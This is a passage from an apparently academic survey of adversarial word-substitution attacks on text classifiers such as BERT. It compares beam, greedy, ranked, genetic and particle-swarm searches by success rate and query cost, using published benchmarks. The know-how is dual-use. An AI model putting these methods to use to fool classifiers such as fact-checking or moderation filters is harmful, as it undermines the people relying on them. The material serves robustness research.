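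The attack succeeded on 97% of texts overall. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 99%, but on rumour detection the success rate was only 80% against BERT and 87% against RoBERTa. Rumour detection also took the most queries. *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024* (Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter, 2024), an earlier report on the same attack, gives an average of 10,619 queries per text against BERT, compared with 4,425 for a genetic algorithm that succeeded on 46% of texts. Against the LSTM on biased news, however, beam search needed fewer queries than the genetic algorithm, 937 compared with 2,029.

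These comparisons cannot show how much beam search contributed. BeamAttack drew its substitutes from a different source than the genetic algorithm did, and it could also delete words. The team chose the beam width, the number of proposals and the ranking method separately for each combination of task and victim classifier. Any of these differences could have raised the success rate, even with a greedy search.

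Fazla and colleagues tested different beam widths on 30 propaganda texts. The success rate against RoBERTa rose from 93% at a width of 10 to 100% at a width of 20, a difference of two texts. The average number of queries rose from 531 to 1,334, and reached 16,500 at a width of 100. In every run, they set the number of proposals per word equal to the beam width, so a wider beam also had more substitutes to choose from. They did not test a width of 1, which is greedy search, so this test also leaves open whether beam search does better than greedy search.

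Most of the successful BeamAttack examples that people checked were not valid adversarial examples. The team had entered BeamAttack in a 2024 competition, and the organisers' paper, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reports the human ratings. Raters compared 100 successful attacks from each team with the original texts, all from the fact-checking task with RoBERTa as the victim. They judged that 7% of BeamAttack's examples preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. One altered claim read "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants", with "pants" replacing "together".

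Fact-checking is a hard test because changing a single date can make a true claim false, and two other teams that replaced words scored only 11% and 14%. But Przybyła and colleagues also blame the way BeamAttack chose substitutes, which was based on the surrounding words and not on the word being replaced. The automatic measures did not reveal this problem, and on the same task and victim classifier, BeamAttack had the best combined score of any team for fooling the classifier while staying close to the original. It fooled RoBERTa on every text, but if the 100 rated examples are typical, only about 7% of those successes would count as adversarial examples.

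## Ranking words by importance before substituting

In each round, greedy search tries substitutes at every remaining position and then changes only one word. A method that uses fewer queries scores each word for importance at the start, sorts the words by score and substitutes them in that order. TextFooler uses such a word importance ranking, and newer attacks still do. The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) gives "hate" the highest priority in one example sentence and replaces it with "abhor".

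### The two stages

The first stage is step 1 below, and the second is the loop that follows it:

1. Score the importance of every word in the original text, and sort the words from most to least important.
2. Take the next word on the list and try each of its permitted substitutes in the current text.
3. Make the version with the highest score the new current text. If the victim mislabels it, stop.
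4. Otherwise, return to step 2. The search fails when it reaches the end of the list.

In the toy case of ten words with three substitutes each, a simple ranking takes 10 queries, one per word. The second stage takes at most 30, which makes 40 in total, compared with 165 for full greedy search. If three replacements are enough, the search needs 10 + 9 = 19 queries instead of 81. For W words with T substitutes each, the worst case is

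W + W × T = W(T + 1)

which is of order WT. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the worst case instead of roughly quadrupling it.

Jin and colleagues' measurements fit this formula. TextFooler averaged 126 queries against an LSTM on film reviews of 20 words, and 3,343 on real and fake news articles averaging 885 words. The articles were 44 times as long and took 27 times as many queries.

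Implementations differ in which substitute they keep. The version that Yoo and colleagues benchmarked accepts the best substitute even if it lowers the score, as their full greedy search does. TextFooler replaces a word only if some substitute makes the victim less confident in the true class. If several substitutes change the label, it picks the one that keeps the text closest in meaning to the original.

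### Five ways to order the words

Yoo and colleagues tested five orders. One replaces each word in turn with the "unknown" token, which stands for any word outside the victim's vocabulary, and measures how far the probability of the true class falls:

S_i = F_y(x) − F_y(x with word i unknown)

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced this score for an attack that misspells words. A victim model with a fixed vocabulary treats most misspelled words as unknown, so the score measures the effect of the misspelling almost exactly. In a synonym attack, the substitute is usually in the victim's vocabulary, so the score gives only a rough indication of the substitute's effect.

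TextFooler deletes the word instead. If the deletion changes the label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the probability of the new class to the fall in the probability of the true one. With two classes, this doubles the word's score, but the words that change the label already had the largest falls, so the order stays the same. With three or more classes, the order can change. The benchmark's version leaves out this extra term.

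Probability weighted word saliency, or PWWS, also takes into account how well the available substitutes work. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, combine the unknown-token score S_i, which they call saliency, with ΔP_i, the largest fall in the true class's probability that any substitute for word i achieves on the original text:

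H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i, where softmax(S)_i = e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)

The sum in the denominator is the same for every word, so the order depends only on e^(S_i) × ΔP_i. Since S_i is a difference between two probabilities, it normally lies between 0 and 1, and e^(S_i) between 1 and 2.72. ΔP_i therefore mostly determines the order, and the saliency adjusts it. In an invented example, "masterpiece" has a saliency of 0.40 but its best substitute lowers the probability by only 0.05, while "enjoyable" has a saliency of 0.10 and a substitute that lowers it by 0.20. The unknown-token ranking puts "masterpiece" first. PWWS scores "masterpiece" at 1.49 × 0.05 = 0.07 and "enjoyable" at 1.11 × 0.20 = 0.22, so it attacks "enjoyable" first.

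To find ΔP_i, PWWS must try every substitute for every word. In the toy case this takes 10 + 30 = 40 queries before the search replaces anything, which is the most a whole search with one of the simpler rankings can take. The original algorithm keeps the substitutes it found while ranking, so each later replacement takes at most one more query. The benchmark's version tries the substitutes again in the partly changed text, which can take another 27 queries (the three for the first word are already stored). The total is still of order WT, but the number of queries needed for ranking now grows with T.

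The remaining two orders need no ranking queries. One ranks words by the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the victim's loss is to small changes in a word's vector. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so TextAttack marks this ranking as not black-box. The other order is random, and Yoo and colleagues included it to find out how much ranking contributes.

### When the order matters

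The table shows success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. It includes full greedy search for comparison.

| Order | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Gradient | 33.2% (55) | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) |
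| Random | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Full greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |

With HowNet substitutes, the unknown-token ranking raised the share of texts on which the attack fooled BERT by 20 percentage points over a random order, while using only 65 more queries. With embedding substitutes, it gained 3.3 points and tripled the number of queries. With WordNet substitutes, it gained 1.4 points, and the deletion ranking gained only 0.4. For all five pairs of victim model and dataset in the benchmark, the unknown-token ranking gained most over a random order with HowNet, between 2.5 and 20 points, and it never gained more than 3.3 points with the other two sources.

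With no limit on queries, a search can try every word on the list in any order, so the order can affect the success rate only through the effect of earlier replacements on later ones. For example, each replacement tends to move the text further from the original, until no further change passes the whole-text similarity test. A random order can reach that limit by replacing words that hardly affect the prediction. HowNet offers many substitutes for each word, which gives the search many chances to make such replacements.

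A poor word order wastes far fewer queries in the embedding space. Berger and colleagues found that words in the vocabulary have an average of 0.72 neighbours that pass the benchmark's word-similarity threshold. Most words in a text therefore have no substitute, and a search in any order soon tries the few substitutes that exist. WordNet differs from HowNet in both the number of substitutes and the type of whole-text constraint, and either difference could explain WordNet's near-ties.

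Two other experiments support the idea that order matters most when an attack is limited in how much of the text it can change. Berger and colleagues removed all the constraints and allowed 50 neighbours per word. On MR, the unknown-token ranking and random order then both fooled BERT on 99.6% of texts, but random order changed 20.2% of the words, compared with 16.6% for the ranking. Jin and colleagues instead held the perturbation rate at the level TextFooler had needed with its ranking. Their accuracy figures imply that random order cut the success rate against BERT from 87% to 21% on MR, from 87% to 14% on AG News and from 96% to 34% on SNLI. They conclude that the attack is ineffective without the ranking, but this holds only if the attacker isn't allowed to change more words to compensate.

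The order of substitution affects the success rate even when the total change to the text is not restricted. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, compared their ranking method with random order, using WordNet substitutes and no constraint except matching parts of speech. Random order lowered the success rate against BERT from 96.4% to 90.5% on IMDB and from 92.6% to 87.3% on Yelp. Since there was no limit on whole-text similarity, the loss probably came from the substitutes themselves. The search picks each one to suit the current text, and a choice that suits an early version may work badly after later substitutions.

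Even where ranking hardly changes the success rate, the attack changes fewer words. With WordNet substitutes on Yelp, attacks on BERT changed 11.2% of the input words in random order, 9.0% with the unknown-token ranking and 4.8% with full greedy search.

The unknown-token ranking succeeded at least as often as the gradient ranking in 12 of the benchmark's 15 combinations, although Jin and colleagues call selecting important words trivial for an attacker who can inspect the gradients. On SNLI with HowNet substitutes, the gradient ranking had a success rate of 68.4%, compared with 82.6% for random order. Yoo and colleagues do not explain this. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a word's vector, and replacing the word can change the vector a lot, but that alone would not make the ranking worse than random order. Gradients did better in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity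 (GPS)* (2025), a study of how to detect adversarial texts, where they were the best of several measures for locating words that an attacker had already changed.

### PWWS against full greedy search

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with other ways of ordering the words on six pairs of victim and dataset, using the same sources of substitutes throughout. Ranking by saliency alone was not clearly better than taking the words from left to right. It left the victim with lower accuracy in three cases, higher in two and the same in one. PWWS left the victim with the lowest accuracy in all six, 1.9 to 9.5 points below the saliency ranking. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying the actual substitutes before choosing the order.

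In one example, a negative film review gives the film "1/10". The saliency ranking led to 16 replacements, including "taradiddle" for "story" and "nozzle" for "nose", before the victim classifier labeled the review positive. PWWS made a single change, putting a 7 into the rating. It picked the most effective word first, although the new rating is not a synonym for the old one.

In the benchmark, the largest gap between PWWS and the simpler rankings appeared on MR with HowNet substitutes. PWWS fooled BERT on 73.6% of texts, while the unknown-token and deletion rankings each fooled it on 53.6%, less than five percentage points above random order. Full greedy search reached 78.6% and used 214 queries, compared with 205 for PWWS.

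PWWS used more queries than full greedy search in eight of the 15 combinations, all on the short texts of MR and SNLI. This happens because the PWWS ranking includes every query of the first greedy round (30 in the toy case), plus one set of queries for the saliencies (another 10). In the toy case, PWWS therefore takes more queries than greedy search if one replacement is enough (40 against 30), but fewer if the attack needs three (46 against 81). On MR with embedding substitutes, successful attacks typically change only one or two words.

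Yoo and colleagues report that greedy search outperformed PWWS by 2.5% on average. This appears to be a relative difference, because the two methods' success rates differ by an average of only about 1.5 percentage points. PWWS had the higher success rate in two combinations of model, dataset and substitution method, by 1.9 points against BERT on Yelp with HowNet substitutes and by 0.4 points against BERT on MR with embeddings.

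PWWS might be a reasonable choice for attacking long texts with a moderate query budget. On Yelp, it used between 27% and 46% of the queries that greedy search needed, and its success rate was at most 5 points lower. It also succeeded more often than the unknown-token ranking in all six Yelp combinations. Yoo and colleagues question whether PWWS is useful at all, since greedy search succeeds more often and the simpler rankings use fewer queries. Their criticism is fair for short texts but too harsh for long ones.

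### When ranking costs more than it saves

On SNLI with embedding substitutes, the unknown-token ranking fooled BERT on 19.3% of texts with an average of 22 queries. Full greedy search fooled it on 19.8% with 7 queries, and random order on 18.3% with 5. The difference between 22 and 5 implies that about 17 queries were used for ranking. That is more than the eight or so words in the second sentence of an SNLI example, which suggests that the search ranked words in the first sentence too.

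A ranking query for a word with no permitted substitute is wasted, and greedy search never makes one. If one replacement is enough, greedy search takes W × T queries and the ranked search takes W + T. Ranking is then cheaper only if

T > W / (W − 1)

or slightly more than one substitute per word. In the embedding space the average is probably lower than that. If the attack needs k replacements, greedy search takes roughly k × W × T queries while the cost of ranking stays at W, so ranking starts to pay once k × T exceeds about 1. On MR, where the texts are longer, the two methods were close: 28 queries for the unknown-token ranking and 35 for greedy search.

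The number of available substitutes can reverse which method needs fewer queries, even on the same dataset. When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints on SNLI, greedy search needed an average of 422 queries and the unknown-token ranking needed 85, and both fooled BERT on every text. Under the benchmark's constraints, an attacker could avoid many of the wasted queries by first checking which words have a permitted substitute, which requires no queries, and ranking only those.

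### What a fixed order misses

The search ranks the words once, on the original text, although every replacement can change how much the other words matter. Suppose the victim classifier gives a review that calls a film "funny" and "charming" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Deleting either word lowers this only to 0.93, because the other still signals a good review, so both rank low. Once the search has replaced "charming", deleting "funny" might lower the probability to 0.45. But "funny" keeps its low rank, so the search may change several less useful words before reaching it.

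*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) reports that replacing words in a static order always led to local optima and too many replacements, so it proposes an order that adapts during the search. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) measures each position's importance on the partly changed texts. *HQA-Attack* (2024) raises the same objection to attacks that start from a heavily altered text and restore the original words in a predetermined order, because each restored word changes the text the order was meant for.

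Revising the order costs queries. If the search scored all the remaining words again before each replacement, the toy case would take up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 ranking queries and 30 for the substitutes, or 85 in total. The general formula is

W(W + 1)/2 + W × T

This grows with the square of the text's length, as full greedy search does, but the squared term is no longer multiplied by T. With 12 substitutes per word, the worst case would be 175 queries, compared with 660 for greedy search.

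The scores can also be misleading. Maheshwary and colleagues object that removing a word changes the text's meaning, so an attacker cannot tell whether the victim model's output changed because that word was missing or because the text now means something else. For example, deleting "never" from "the plot is never dull" turns praise into criticism, so a good classifier should change its answer. "Never" would rank near the top, but TextFooler then removes it from the list as a stop word, which wastes the query used to score it.

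Replacing words with the unknown token instead of deleting them makes little difference, and the two rankings were never more than 1.6 points apart in the benchmark. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (2022) uses neither method and scores each word by the largest change in probability that any of its candidate substitutes produces. The attack could then use any text it queries, but the ranking takes W × T queries, the same as the first round of full greedy search.

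## Genetic and particle-swarm search

Population-based search keeps many altered texts at once and combines them, so a changed word can return to its original form or receive a different substitute. Greedy, beam and ranked searches, by contrast, add replacements one at a time and never undo them. The benchmark includes two population-based searches, the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues and the particle-swarm method of Zang and colleagues. Both need access to the classifier's scores, and both use randomness, so two runs on the same text can produce different results.

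### One generation of the genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, here 60 altered versions of the original text, and replaces it with a new generation each round. Its basic operation, mutation, picks a word at random, favouring words with many substitutes, then tries each substitute and keeps the one with the highest score. Mutating the original text 60 times produces the first population. In the ten-word toy case, this gives at most ten different texts, one for each position, so many of the 60 are duplicates.

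Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. Score every text in the population. If the victim mislabels the highest-scoring text, stop.
2. Copy that text unchanged into the next generation.
3. For each of the other 59 places, draw two parents at random. The chance of drawing a text is proportional to its score, so a text that scores 0.60 comes up three times as often as one that scores 0.20.
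4. Combine the two parents into a child by crossover, choosing each word from either parent at random.
5. Mutate the child and add it to the next generation.

The search fails if it has not found an adversarial example after 20 generations.

Low-scoring texts can survive this process, which sometimes helps. Greedy search failed on the two-word review "great fun". The best substitute for "great" gives "terrific fun", which scores 0.30, and the only substitute for "fun" gives "great entertainment", which scores 0.10. A beam of width 2 would drop "great entertainment", but about 20 of the 60 texts in the first genetic population would have that wording, and some of their children probably would too. Mutation then tries both substitutes for "great" and finds "tremendous entertainment", which scores 0.60 and fools the victim.

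Alzantot and colleagues tested whether the population was necessary by repeatedly mutating a single text instead. On IMDB, this fooled the victim model in 52% of cases and changed 19% of the words, while the genetic algorithm succeeded in 97% of cases and changed 14.7%. On SNLI, repeated mutation never succeeded within the limit on changed words. However, repeated mutation is a weak baseline because it picks words at random, and full greedy search would have been a fairer comparison.

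### One iteration of particle-swarm search

Particle swarm optimization imitates a flock of birds. In its original form, each particle is a point moving through a continuous space. It is drawn towards the best point it has visited itself and the best point that any particle has visited. Zang and colleagues adapted the method to text, where the terms have the following meanings:

- A particle's *position* is a complete text. Each word is one coordinate, and its possible values are the original word and its substitutes.
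- Its *velocity* is a list of numbers, one per word, that set how likely each word is to change when the particle moves.
- Its *personal best* is the highest-scoring text it has been so far.
- The *global best* is the highest-scoring text that any particle has been.

The swarm has 60 particles, each of which starts as the original text with one word replaced. An iteration first updates the velocity of every word in every particle:

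new v = ω × v + (1 − ω) × [I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

Here x is the particle's current word at that position, and p and g are the words at the same position in its personal best and the global best. The function I compares two words, and the weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the search. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), then turns the velocity v into a probability.

In TextAttack's code, I is 3 if the two words differ and −3 if they match. Suppose a word has a velocity of 0 and differs from the corresponding word in both best texts. Early in the search, when ω is 0.8, its new velocity is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 77%. Near the end, when ω is 0.2, its new velocity is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which gives a probability of 99%.

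The particle may first move towards its personal best, copying each word from that text with a probability set by the word's velocity. It may then move towards the global best in the same way. The chance of the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search, while the chance of the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Particles therefore explore separately at first and gather around the best text later.

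After moving, a particle may mutate, with a probability of 1 minus twice the share of words that differ from the original. A text with 10% of its words changed therefore has an 80% chance of mutating, and a text with half or more changed never mutates. The search stops when the victim model misclassifies any particle, or after 20 iterations.

The formula in the paper by Zang and colleagues differs from the code. In the paper, I is 1 if the words match and −1 if they differ. Taken literally, this would make a particle least likely to copy the words in which it differs from the best texts, which are the only words that copying can change. The sign is probably a misprint.

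### What the two methods cost

For a population of p texts and at most g rounds, Yoo and colleagues give the number of queries as O(gpT) for the genetic algorithm and O(gpWT) for the swarm. With the standard settings, p = 60 and g = 20, the toy case comes to

20 × 60 × 3 = 3,600 queries

for the genetic algorithm and ten times as many, 36,000, for the swarm. The worst case for a beam of width 8 is 1,110.

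The extra factor W comes from mutation. The genetic algorithm tries the substitutes for one word, whereas TextAttack's swarm tries every substitute at every position, as a round of greedy search does, and then picks one of the best at random. A comment in the code describes this step as very slow. Zang and colleagues say only that mutation replaces a random word, which could take a single query. Much of the query count therefore comes from TextAttack's way of mutating, not from the swarm's movement.

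These totals are approximate. Reusing stored outputs saves many queries, especially early on, when the population contains duplicates. But TextAttack's genetic algorithm also scores each child before mutating it, and if no substitute for the chosen word raises the score, it tries another word. Its worst case is therefore higher than gpT.

Text length matters less than in beam search because the population size and the maximum number of rounds are fixed in advance. In beam search, a longer text gives the algorithm more positions to try in each round and also allows more rounds. The table applies the formulas to texts with three substitutes per word:

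| Words in text | Beam, width 8 | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,110 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| 20 | 4,620 | 3,600 | 72,000 |
| 150 | 268,650 | 3,600 | 540,000 |

By these formulas, beam search needs more queries than the genetic algorithm once a text reaches 18 words, and more than particle-swarm search once it reaches 301, regardless of how many substitutes each word has. Real searches usually stop well before the worst case, and beam search can stop after a round or two, so in practice the genetic algorithm needs fewer queries only on longer texts.

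### Results in the benchmark

The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Dataset | Substitutes | Beam, width 8 | Genetic algorithm | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Embeddings | 42.7% (5,546) | 37.6% (5,098) | 47.2% (20,279) |
| Yelp | HowNet | 95.6% (19,810) | 89.3% (11,015) | 96.6% (62,346) |
| Yelp | WordNet | 67.3% (9,674) | 62.1% (8,257) | 74.9% (28,971) |
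| MR | Embeddings | 21.8% (175) | 21.8% (516) | 21.8% (2,413) |
| MR | HowNet | 81.2% (632) | 80.0% (1,670) | 82.4% (2,039) |
| MR | WordNet | 65.8% (303) | 65.6% (1,063) | 65.4% (2,078) |

The genetic algorithm used more queries than the beam of width 8 in 11 of the benchmark's 15 combinations of victim, dataset and substitutes. The four exceptions were all on Yelp, as one would expect from the formulas. It had a higher success rate than the beam in only one combination, the LSTM on MR with embedding substitutes, where it succeeded on 39.0% of texts and the beam on 38.6%, a difference of two texts out of 500. Yoo and colleagues call the genetic algorithm "generally strictly worse" than this beam.

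It did better against simpler searches. As in the swap experiment of Morris and colleagues, it usually succeeded more often than a ranked search, beating the unknown-token ranking in 14 of the 15 combinations. It also beat full greedy search in all nine combinations on the short texts of MR and SNLI, but in only one of six on Yelp. It seems to do worse on long texts, where a randomly chosen word is less likely to matter.

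Researchers still use genetic search in new attacks. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) introduces GAversary, which picks words at random to avoid local optima and uses word vectors to keep the meaning close to the original. The paper reports that GAversary reduces accuracy more than other attacks do. However, this comparison is between complete attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of the search.

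The particle swarm had the highest success rate outright in nine of the 15 combinations and tied for the highest in three more, all with embedding substitutes. On average, its success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than that of the beam of width 8, and it used 6.3 times as many queries. The query ratio excludes BERT on SNLI with embedding substitutes, where both searches fooled the victim on 20.1% of texts but the swarm used 1,248 queries and the beam 18. Including that case raises the ratio to 10.8.

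Almost all of the gain came from long texts, so neither average describes a typical case. On Yelp, the swarm's success rate was on average 2.8 points higher than the beam's, and it used 2.5 to 3.9 times as many queries. On MR and SNLI, the average gain was 0.1 points, and the swarm's success rate was lower than the beam's in three of the nine combinations.

Particle-swarm search had its best result against BERT on Yelp with WordNet substitutes, where it fooled the classifier on 74.9% of texts, compared with 67.3% for beam search. However, it used three times as many queries as beam search and changed more words. On texts that every search attacked successfully, it changed 9.7% of the words, compared with 4.5% for beam search.

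### A second comparison

In a later study, *PARSE*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) got results consistent with the benchmark's for the swarm but not for the genetic algorithm. They compared the same searches while testing their own, which came close to the swarm's success rate with far fewer queries. They held the search space fixed within each comparison and used the same population of 60 and limit of 20 iterations. They attacked an LSTM and a convolutional network and averaged the results over five runs.

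On MR, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than both beam search with width 8 and particle-swarm search in all four combinations. Its lead over beam search was 1.9 to 7.0 percentage points. On Yelp, its success rate was slightly lower than beam search's in every combination where both finished.

Both studies include an LSTM on MR with HowNet substitutes. The genetic algorithm's success rate was almost the same in each, 88.6% for Yoo and colleagues and 88.4% for Zhan and colleagues, but beam search's was 88.8% in the first study and 83.7% in the second. The classifiers, sampled texts and exact constraints differed, and any of these could have made beam search less effective. So whether the genetic algorithm is strictly worse than beam search depends on the setting, at least for short texts. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments on MR, the genetic algorithm still needed two to five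 times as many queries as beam search.

They also found that, on Yelp with HowNet substitutes, the swarm took about 4.7 days to attack the convolutional network on 500 texts, while the beam took 2.4 days. With substitutes from word vectors, the swarm completed only 168 of the 500 texts in a week and the beam completed 287.

### Zang and colleagues' own comparison

The paper that introduced the particle-swarm attack already contained a comparison in shared search spaces. Zang and colleagues combined three sources of substitutes with three searches: the swarm, the genetic algorithm and PWWS, which they call greedy. They attacked 1,000 texts from each of IMDB, SNLI and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 17 words. They used only texts of 10 to 100 words and rejected any adversarial example with more than 25% of its words changed. These are the success rates against BERT:

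| Substitutes | Search | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and language model | PWWS | 62.5% | 56.2% | 42.4% |
| Embeddings and language model | Genetic algorithm | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| Embeddings and language model | Particle swarm | 93.6% | 74.4% | 53.1% |
| WordNet | PWWS | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| WordNet | Genetic algorithm | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
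| HowNet | PWWS | 80.5% | 74.8% | 66.3% |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

The table omits the genetic algorithm with HowNet substitutes because the six figures the paper prints for it, three for each victim, are identical to those for the particle swarm with embedding substitutes. This is almost certainly a copying error.

Zang and colleagues concluded that the swarm consistently outperformed the other two searches, and the benchmark largely confirms this. The swarm had a higher success rate than PWWS in all 15 of the benchmark's combinations, and matched or beat the genetic algorithm in 13. The differences were mostly smaller in the benchmark, though. Against BERT, the swarm beat PWWS by 10 to 31 points in Zang and colleagues' tests and by 0.3 to 16.7 points in the benchmark. The two studies used different constraints and texts, which may explain the smaller differences.

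Zang and colleagues did not test beam search or a greedy search that reconsiders every position in each round. PWWS replaces words in a fixed order, so the swarm's better results against it do not show that a population is needed. Much of the swarm's advantage disappears when it is compared with beam search.

The benchmark gives less support to their claim that the swarm is efficient. When they varied the population size and the number of iterations, the swarm beat the genetic algorithm throughout, most clearly when both numbers were small. But they compared the searches at equal numbers of iterations, not queries. In the benchmark, the swarm used 2.4 to 5.7 times as many queries as the genetic algorithm on Yelp.

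### Were these methods at a disadvantage?

The standard settings seem poorly suited to both the shortest and longest texts in the benchmark. A population of 60 is large for an SNLI sentence, which may have only a few permitted one-word changes. With embedding substitutes on SNLI, the genetic algorithm needed 78 queries to reach nearly the same success rate against BERT as beam search reached with 18. A smaller population would probably have used fewer queries and succeeded almost as often. Zang and colleagues' tests suggest that the swarm in particular works well with a small population.

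On long texts, the limit of 20 generations may be too low for the genetic algorithm. A child inherits about half of each parent's changes and gains one by mutation, so the number of changed words rises by roughly one per generation. After 20 generations, a typical text has about 20 changed words, many at positions that hardly affect the prediction. More generations might raise the success rate on Yelp, but the extra queries would eliminate the genetic algorithm's query advantage there.

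The swarm in TextAttack also differs from the published one. Zang and colleagues set the maximum velocity to 1, which keeps the probability of copying a word between 27% and 73%. TextAttack sets it to 3, which widens the range to about 5% to 95%, and attributes that value to the original paper.

A GitHub user noticed a potentially more serious problem in TextAttack's code. The function that moves a particle should receive the particle's own text first and the best text second, but the code the user quotes passes them in the opposite order. If the search runs this way, it starts from a copy of the best text and replaces some of its words with the particle's. Because the probability of replacement is highest where the two texts differ, a particle would keep nearly all of its own words late in the search, when it should be converging on the global best. If the benchmark used the same code, its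 results understate or overstate the intended algorithm's performance, and only a new run could show which.

Particle-swarm search has no single standard version. TextAttack now includes a variant called LEAP, which gives each particle its own ω and always mutates to the best available text instead of drawing one at random. LEAP still tests every substitute at every position, so each mutation takes as many queries as before.

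The effect of the constraint checks that Yoo and colleagues added is harder to assess, because they do not report how often all the retries failed. On MR and SNLI, the checks probably did little harm to either method, since both finished within 1.2 points of the width-8 beam in every combination. On Yelp, the genetic algorithm trailed the beam by 0.3 to 6.3 points, and failed crossovers could be part of the reason. But the swarm had a similar check on the same texts and still achieved the highest success rate.

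## How much the search algorithm changes the success rate

Particle-swarm search usually had the highest success rate in the benchmark, but it often beat beam search by only a percentage point or two. The gap between the most and least successful searches is much larger and depends on the search space. The table gives that gap for attacks on BERT with no limit on queries. The last column leaves out random word order and gradient ranking. Yoo and colleagues included random order only to measure the value of ranking, and gradient ranking needs the model's parameters.

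| Dataset | Substitutes | Lowest | Highest | Gap | Gap without random order and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Embeddings | 29.9% | 47.2% | 17.3 | 14.0 |
| Yelp | HowNet | 72.3% | 96.6% | 24.3 | 7.3 |
| Yelp | WordNet | 53.7% | 74.9% | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| MR | Embeddings | 17.0% | 21.8% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| MR | HowNet | 48.8% | 82.4% | 33.6 | 28.8 |
| MR | WordNet | 53.4% | 65.8% | 12.4 | 11.8 |

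Most of the gap on Yelp with HowNet substitutes disappears in the last column, because all the remaining searches succeeded on at least 89% of texts. The gap on MR with HowNet substitutes stays near 30 points, because the unknown-token and deletion rankings both succeeded on only 53.6%.

The success rates of greedy search, beam search and the swarm differ by at most 8 percentage points in five of the table's six rows, and by at most 12 in the sixth. Yoo and colleagues write that the choice of search can have a "modest impact" on the success rate, which is a fair description of these differences but wrong for some of the differences between these searches and a fixed ranking. On MR with HowNet substitutes, greedy search fooled BERT on 125 more of the 500 texts than the unknown-token ranking did, a gain of 25 percentage points that cut the number of failures by more than half.

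In the texts that every search attacked successfully, greedy search changed about 6% of the words, or roughly one word in a 20-word review. The limit on whole-text similarity may therefore have stopped the ranking-based search after one or two poorly chosen replacements.

### The effect of the search space

Changing the search space affected the success rate more than changing the search algorithm did. Against BERT on Yelp, greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of texts with embedding substitutes and on 93.2% of the same texts with HowNet substitutes. This 53.7-point rise is more than twice the largest gap between searches on Yelp. The same switch raised the success rate of every search by between 42 and 60 points. Even random order with HowNet substitutes (72.3%) did better than the swarm with embedding substitutes (47.2%).

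Excluding the gradient ranking, the benchmark has nine searches in three spaces, which gives 27 success rates for BERT on each dataset. In a simple analysis of variance, differences between the spaces account for about 92% of the variance in these rates on Yelp and 87% on MR. The searches, and the way their ranking shifts from space to space, account for the rest. These shares would change with other spaces, and the benchmark's three differ widely. Still, the result agrees with the swap experiment by Morris and colleagues, in which the constraints mattered much more than the search.

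The effect of the search algorithm also depends on the source of substitutes. On MR, the unknown-token ranking fooled BERT slightly more often with WordNet substitutes (55.6%) than with HowNet substitutes (53.6%), while greedy search succeeded much more often with HowNet (78.6%) than with WordNet (59.4%). HowNet's larger supply of substitutes makes BERT more vulnerable, but a researcher who used only the ranking would miss this because the ranking doesn't exploit the additional substitutes.

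In some experiments, the choice of search algorithm affects the success rate as much as the choice of substitutes, or more. Zang and colleagues found this on IMDB, where replacing PWWS with particle swarm search raised the success rate against BERT by 18 to 31 points, depending on the substitutes. Replacing embedding substitutes with HowNet substitutes raised it by 18 points for PWWS but only 5 for particle swarm search, whose success rate was already near the maximum. On SNLI, the substitutes mattered more, adding 24 to 26 points compared with 10 to 13 from the search algorithm.

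### Sampling error

Some of the smaller gaps between searches could be due to chance. For a success rate p measured on n texts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for the 1,000 texts from Yelp and 2.2 points for the 500 from MR. If two searches had attacked separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their success rates would be about 1.4 times as large, so a gap of up to 4.4 points on Yelp or 6.2 on MR could easily arise by chance.

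But all the searches attacked the same texts, so a text that both searches fool, or that neither does, adds nothing to the difference. Only the texts on which they disagree matter. Let b be the number of texts on which only one search succeeds, and c the number on which only the other does. The difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of approximately

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

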